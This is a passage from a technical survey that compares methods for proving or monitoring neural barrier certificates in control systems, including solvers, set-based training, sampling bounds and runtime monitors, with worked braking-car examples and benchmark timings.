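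The method spent nearly all of those 8.6 hours listing the regions. It then tested them in 13 seconds and disproved the certificate. Because it lists every region before testing any, listing takes as long for an invalid certificate as for a valid one. Testing each region as soon as it is listed could end many runs on invalid certificates early, although it would not speed up a proof.

None of the four systems includes a learned policy, which would add a second network to the dynamics. The method also relies on continuous time, because in discrete time a check has to cover the interior of the certified set as well as its boundary.

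### A solver as the adversary

In counterexample-guided synthesis, a solver replaces the gradient-based adversary. The solver searches for a state that satisfies a formula such as "h(s) ≥ 0 and h(s′) < 0", and either returns one for training or proves that there is none. A gradient-based adversary can also find counterexamples, but its failure to find one doesn't prove that none exist.

Shakhesi and colleagues built a solver of this kind for control barrier functions in discrete time. It has to show that every certified state has some allowed action that works, so it divides the state space into boxes and treats each box as follows:

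1. Find the best action at the centre of the box. If the centre is certified and even this action fails there, return the centre as a counterexample.
2. Compute a lower bound on the barrier condition over the whole box, using that same action everywhere. Approve the box if the bound passes or if the whole box lies outside the certified set.
3. Otherwise cut the box in two and treat each half in the same way.

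To allow for disturbances, they tighten the condition to

h(T(s, a)) ≥ (1 − α)h(s) + L·w,

where T gives the next state without a disturbance, w is the largest possible disturbance and L bounds the slope of h. A disturbance can lower h by at most L·w, so the extra term cancels its worst effect. The solver also checks that L is large enough.

The solver stops cutting a box once it is smaller than a chosen size and returns the box's centre as a possible counterexample. It can therefore reject a valid barrier, but it never accepts an invalid one.

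The exact barrier for the car, h = d − v²/4, would be rejected in this way. Under full braking h stays constant, so at the boundary the condition holds only with equality. The lower bound over a box is slightly below the true minimum, so the bound is negative in every box that the boundary crosses, however small the box. The more cautious barrier h = d − v²/4 − 0.1v increases by 0.02 at every step while the car brakes. This margin lets boxes about half a metre per second wide pass.

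Shakhesi and colleagues train a neural policy together with h but discard it afterwards, because the solver searches for actions itself. They keep h simple, as a quadratic polynomial, so that a safety filter can use it quickly in operation. The whole loop took about 8 minutes on a system with two coordinates and bounded disturbances, and about 12 minutes on a cart-pole with four coordinates.

The cart-pole result is weaker evidence of scaling than it appears, because the problem is effectively two-dimensional. The unsafe states, the learned barrier and the pole's equations of motion depend only on the pole's angle and angular speed, not on the cart's position or speed. Shakhesi and colleagues acknowledge that the solver's running time grows exponentially with the number of state coordinates.

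### Letting the barrier value fall for a few steps

Wooding and colleagues make certificates easier to find by relaxing the conditions. Their k-inductive certificates let h fall for a few steps as long as it recovers after k steps. With the sign convention used here, the conditions are:

- Initial states: h(s) ≥ 0.
- Unsafe states: h(s) < −(k − 1)ε.
- One step: wherever h(s) ≥ −(k − 1)ε, h falls by at most ε.
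- k steps: wherever h(s) ≥ 0, the value of h after k steps is at least h(s).

A system that starts with h ≥ 0 has h ≥ 0 again after k steps. In between, h can fall by at most ε in each of k − 1 steps, which is too little to reach an unsafe state. For example, with k = 2 and ε = 0.1, h could go from 0.05 to −0.04 and back to 0.06.

They tested the idea on systems with two state coordinates. For the most nonlinear one, they trained a network with four hidden neurons on 1,000 samples, using k = 2. The solver found a counterexample, so they added 20 points around it and retrained. The solver then proved the second network valid. A simpler polynomial system with k = 3 needed seven rounds.

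The proved function fails the conventional condition with k = 1, and Wooding and colleagues conclude that only the relaxed conditions could give a valid certificate. However, their test rules out only that one function. Their conventional condition also forbids h from decreasing at any certified state. They did not test the function against plain invariance, which lets h decrease as long as it stays non-negative.

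A solver needs equations, which a learning system may not have. Wooding and colleagues reconstruct them from a single recorded trajectory. They assume that each coordinate of the next state is a weighted sum of terms from a known list, such as x₁, e^(−x₁) and sin²(x₁), with unknown weights. Noise-free and sufficiently varied data determine the weights exactly. For their most nonlinear system, with six terms, a trajectory of length 7 was enough.

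The braking car would need even less data, because with the terms d, v and 1, three steps of a single stop determine its equations. If the real brakes weaken at high speed, however, the equations need another term. The fit would not reveal this, since three weights can match three recorded steps perfectly whatever the true equations are. The solver could then prove a barrier for the wrong equations. A few more recorded steps would reveal the mismatch.

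### Training until the loss is a proof

Counterexample-guided methods alternate between training and proof. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* merges the two by changing what the loss measures. A hinge loss normally uses the value of h at sampled states. This method applies the hinge to bounds that hold over whole sets:

- the lowest value that h could take at any initial state,
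- the highest value that h could take at any unsafe state,
- the lowest value that ḣ could take in each of many small sets that together cover the boundary.

Zero loss therefore proves all three conditions, and training can stop without a separate check.

The method computes these bounds by passing zonotopes through the network. A zonotope is a centre point plus every combination of a fixed list of vectors with coefficients between −1 and 1. A box is a simple example. A linear layer maps one zonotope exactly onto another. At a nonlinear layer, the method replaces the true set of outputs with a larger zonotope that contains it. A similar backward pass bounds the gradient of h.

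Each update moves the boundary, so the method has to find it again by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding the parts where the bounds show that h cannot be zero.

Bounds on ḣ over a set can be too pessimistic because the method multiplies every possible gradient in the set by every possible motion, even if the two never occur at the same state. For the car with h = d − v²/4 − 0.1v, ḣ is exactly 0.2 at every speed. It is the sum of −v, from the shrinking distance, and v + 0.2, from the falling speed. Over a set that covers speeds from 3 to 4 m/s, the first term ranges from −4 to −3 and the second from 3.2 to 4.2. The computed lower bound is therefore −0.8, and the loss is positive although the barrier is valid. The bound becomes positive if the set spans less than 0.2 m/s. For the exact barrier d − v²/4, ḣ = 0, so the bound is negative over any range of speeds, however narrow.

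The paper compares the method with three tools on 13 benchmark systems. FOSSIL and SynNBC alternate between training a network and verifying it. PRoTECT computes polynomial certificates by optimization, without a network. Each tool ran ten times on each system. The table gives the average time in seconds for eight of the 13 systems, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. A dash means the tool failed or could not handle the system.

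| Benchmark | State coordinates | Set-based | FOSSIL | SynNBC | PRoTECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 | 5.7 (90%) | – | – |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Lyapunov | 3 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 16.9 |
| Peruffo (4D) | 4 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| Peruffo (6D) | 6 | 3.1 | 12.2 (70%) | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Peruffo (8D) | 8 | 1.0 | 47.7 (80%) | 25.6 | 67.8 |
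| Ratschan (9D) | 9 | 1.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

Set-based training succeeded in every run on all 13 systems. FOSSIL did so on ten, PRoTECT on six and SynNBC on five. FOSSIL was faster than set-based training on four of the 13 systems, although the paper calls it consistently slower. On Exponential, FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds and set-based training took 19.0. The advantage of set-based training is clearest on the larger linear systems, but dimension alone does not make a system hard, since FOSSIL proved the nine-dimensional system safe in a single round of training and verification.

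The perfect success rate also depends on choosing a suitable network for each system. A separate experiment tested three networks and four ways of splitting the state space on three of the benchmarks. On Peruffo (4D), a purely linear network always succeeded, but the deepest network succeeded in only 30% to 50% of runs. On Exponential, the linear network never succeeded, and the deepest one succeeded in 0% to 90% of runs, depending on the splitting. When a run fails, the loss stays above zero, which doesn't show whether the system is unsafe, the network is unsuitable or the bounds are too loose.

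Each training pass takes time proportional to the number of sets that cover the boundary. This number can still grow rapidly with dimension if the sets have to be small in every direction. The method also assumes known dynamics and a fixed system.

### Proofs from a grid of samples

Checking individual samples can prove a condition everywhere if there is a limit on how fast the condition changes between them. The sampling bound of Mulagaleti and Del Prete from the previous section uses two such limits, called Lipschitz constants: L_h for the slope of h and L_f for the slope of the dynamics. If two states are ε apart, the values of h one step later differ by at most L_h·L_f·ε. So if h(s′) exceeds this amount at a sample, invariance holds at every state within ε of it.

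For the car with h = d − 2.5v and speeds up to 5 m/s, one step of braking raises h by 0.51 − 0.1v, which is at least 0.01. L_h is about 2.69 and L_f about 1.05, so their product is about 2.83. A sample on the boundary covers only states within 0.01/2.83, or about 0.0035, while a sample with h = 1 covers states within 1.01/2.83, or about 0.36. A grid that is fine only near the boundary therefore avoids most of the samples a uniformly fine grid would need.

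The saving shrinks as the condition to be proved gets stricter, and disappears when that condition differs from the one the samples passed only by the margin. In this example, h rises by at least 0.01 per step at the samples, and one might want to prove that it never falls. The proof then has to allow for changes between samples in the value of h at both the current state and the next one. The formula of Mulagaleti and Del Prete gives a distance of 0.01/(2.83 + 2.69), or about 0.0018, at every state. States deep inside the certified set have no extra room under this condition, so the whole grid has to be equally fine.

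In higher dimensions, even the finer parts of the grid for plain invariance contain too many points to check. A spacing of 0.005 near the boundary requires 200 points per unit of length, or 40,000 in a unit square. The same spacing requires 1.6 billion points in a four-dimensional unit cube and about 10²³ in a ten-dimensional one. Training can help by leaving a larger margin, because the permitted spacing at the boundary is proportional to the margin.

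### What random samples establish

Random sampling avoids this growth because the number of samples needed does not depend on the number of dimensions, but it gives a weaker guarantee. With 10,000 clean samples, the limit from the previous section is about 0.03% of the space with 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 is about 5%. For n clean samples the limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million takes about three million clean samples.

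The samples must be new. If training has already used them, passing the test shows only that the network fits its training data.

The 0.03% also applies only to the distribution the samples came from. A system in operation visits some states far more often than uniform sampling does. The braking car, for instance, ends every stop at a speed close to zero. A violation at those speeds could fill only 0.02% of the sampled region and go undetected in the test, yet still occur in every run.

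Even if the states encountered in operation matched the sampling distribution exactly, a violation rate of 0.03% would not be negligible. A controller that acts ten times a second takes 36,000 steps an hour, so it could encounter about 11 violations an hour. Testing single states cannot determine whether any of these violations leads to an accident.

Testers can bound the probability of an accident by sampling whole runs. If about 300 independent runs from the intended starting distribution all stay safe, the probability of an accident per run is below 1% with 95% confidence. This test doesn't require a barrier. A proved barrier also establishes safety from every starting state in the certified set and for runs of any length, which no finite number of test runs can do.

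### Monitoring an unproved barrier

When a barrier cannot be proved valid, a monitor such as Cao and colleagues' can test it while the system runs. In their monitor, h is a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. A score starts at 1 and grows when h falls, and the monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20.

The 5% limit on false alarms follows from Ville's inequality, a standard result in probability. The inequality applies to any quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not rise on average. The score meets these conditions when the certificate is valid. The limit holds however long the run lasts and whenever the operator looks at the score.

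Cao and colleagues adjust the score's sensitivity, λ, from recent changes in h, giving less weight to older ones. If h has recently been rising, λ is zero and the score stays where it is. They also cap λ at 1/(1 − h), because h can never exceed 1 and a larger λ could make the score negative. (The fixed λ = 5 in the earlier example is safe only if h cannot rise by more than 0.2 in one step.)

Suppose h repeatedly drifts from 0.95 down to 0.75 over 50 steps and back up over the next 50. With the settings of Cao and colleagues, the score passes 20 during the third fall, around step 230. The score of a simpler monitor that only compares the current value of 1 − h with its starting value would never get above 5, because each rise in h cancels the previous fall.

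The monitor is much less useful if h falls once and does not recover. In a steadily falling run, the cap limits the score to at most (1 − h)/(1 − h₀), where h₀ is the starting value of h. If h₀ = 0.9, the score is at most 10 when h reaches zero, so the system can become unsafe without an alarm. This is because a valid certificate allows up to one run in ten from h₀ = 0.9 to end in an accident, so a single run heading for an accident is weak evidence that the certificate is wrong.

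Cao and colleagues also let the alarm threshold change during a run of fixed length. Their default setting, for runs of 400 steps, starts the threshold at about 1,090 and gradually lowers it to 20. This keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 5% for the whole run and below 0.7% for the first half, but it delays true alarms. In the drifting example, the alarm comes at around step 325 instead of around step 230. An impatient setting instead starts the threshold at about 7.4 and raises it to 20. It can react sooner, but the limit on the false-alarm rate rises to about 13.6%.

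These rates apply to a single run because the score resets before each one. With a 5% rate per run, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent runs with a valid certificate could exceed 99%. Keeping that chance at 5% would require a threshold of 2,000 in every run, which would make the monitor slower to detect a real problem. The monitor is also not guaranteed to detect an invalid certificate, so a run without an alarm does not show that the certificate is valid.

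Monitoring needs neither a model of the dynamics nor access to the policy's internals. Cao and colleagues also monitored a vision-language-action policy, a large neural network that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. Evaluating the barrier and updating the score took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average. Fewer runs ended in an unsafe state when an alarm triggered a preset intervention.

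### Choosing a check

Every proof described here applies only to the model supplied to the checker, which consists of the equations, the limits on disturbances and the list of unsafe states. If the real brakes are weaker than in the equations, the proof is still correct for the model but does not apply to the real car. Of the checks described here, only runtime monitoring and test runs on the physical system can reveal this kind of error.

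A proof also applies to only one version of the barrier and, for a barrier certificate, only one policy, so training the two together would require a new proof after each round. The largest Decay network took 8.6 hours to check, and at that rate 15 rounds of training would need more than five days of checking. Using a gradient-based adversary during training and proving only the final version takes less time, but the proof may fail, and training would then have to resume.

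In the table, the costs of box splitting and set-based training include training the barrier.

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | Largest system shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check of linear regions | ReLU network, connected boundary, known dynamics in continuous time | Proof or disproof, though a nonlinear system may leave the result open | 6 coordinates | 4 seconds to 8.6 hours |
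| Solver that splits boxes | Known dynamics, bounded disturbances, simple formula for h | Proof, or a counterexample that may be false | 4 coordinates, of which 2 matter | About 12 minutes |
| Solver with reconstructed equations | Noise-free data, complete list of possible terms | Proof for the reconstructed system | 2 coordinates | 2 to 7 rounds of training in the examples above |
| Set-based training | Known dynamics in continuous time, suitable network | Proof when the loss reaches zero | 9 coordinates | 0.5 to 19 seconds on average |
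| Grid with Lipschitz constants | Reliable upper limits on the slopes of h and of the dynamics | Proof | 2 coordinates | 110,000 to 270,000 samples |
| Random samples | New, independent samples | Violating share below about 3/n at 95% confidence, under the sampling distribution | Any number of coordinates | 10,000 samples for a limit of 0.03% |
| Runtime monitor | States observed during operation | False alarms in at most 5% of runs, but no guarantee of detection | Vision-language-action robot policy | 0.43 milliseconds per step |
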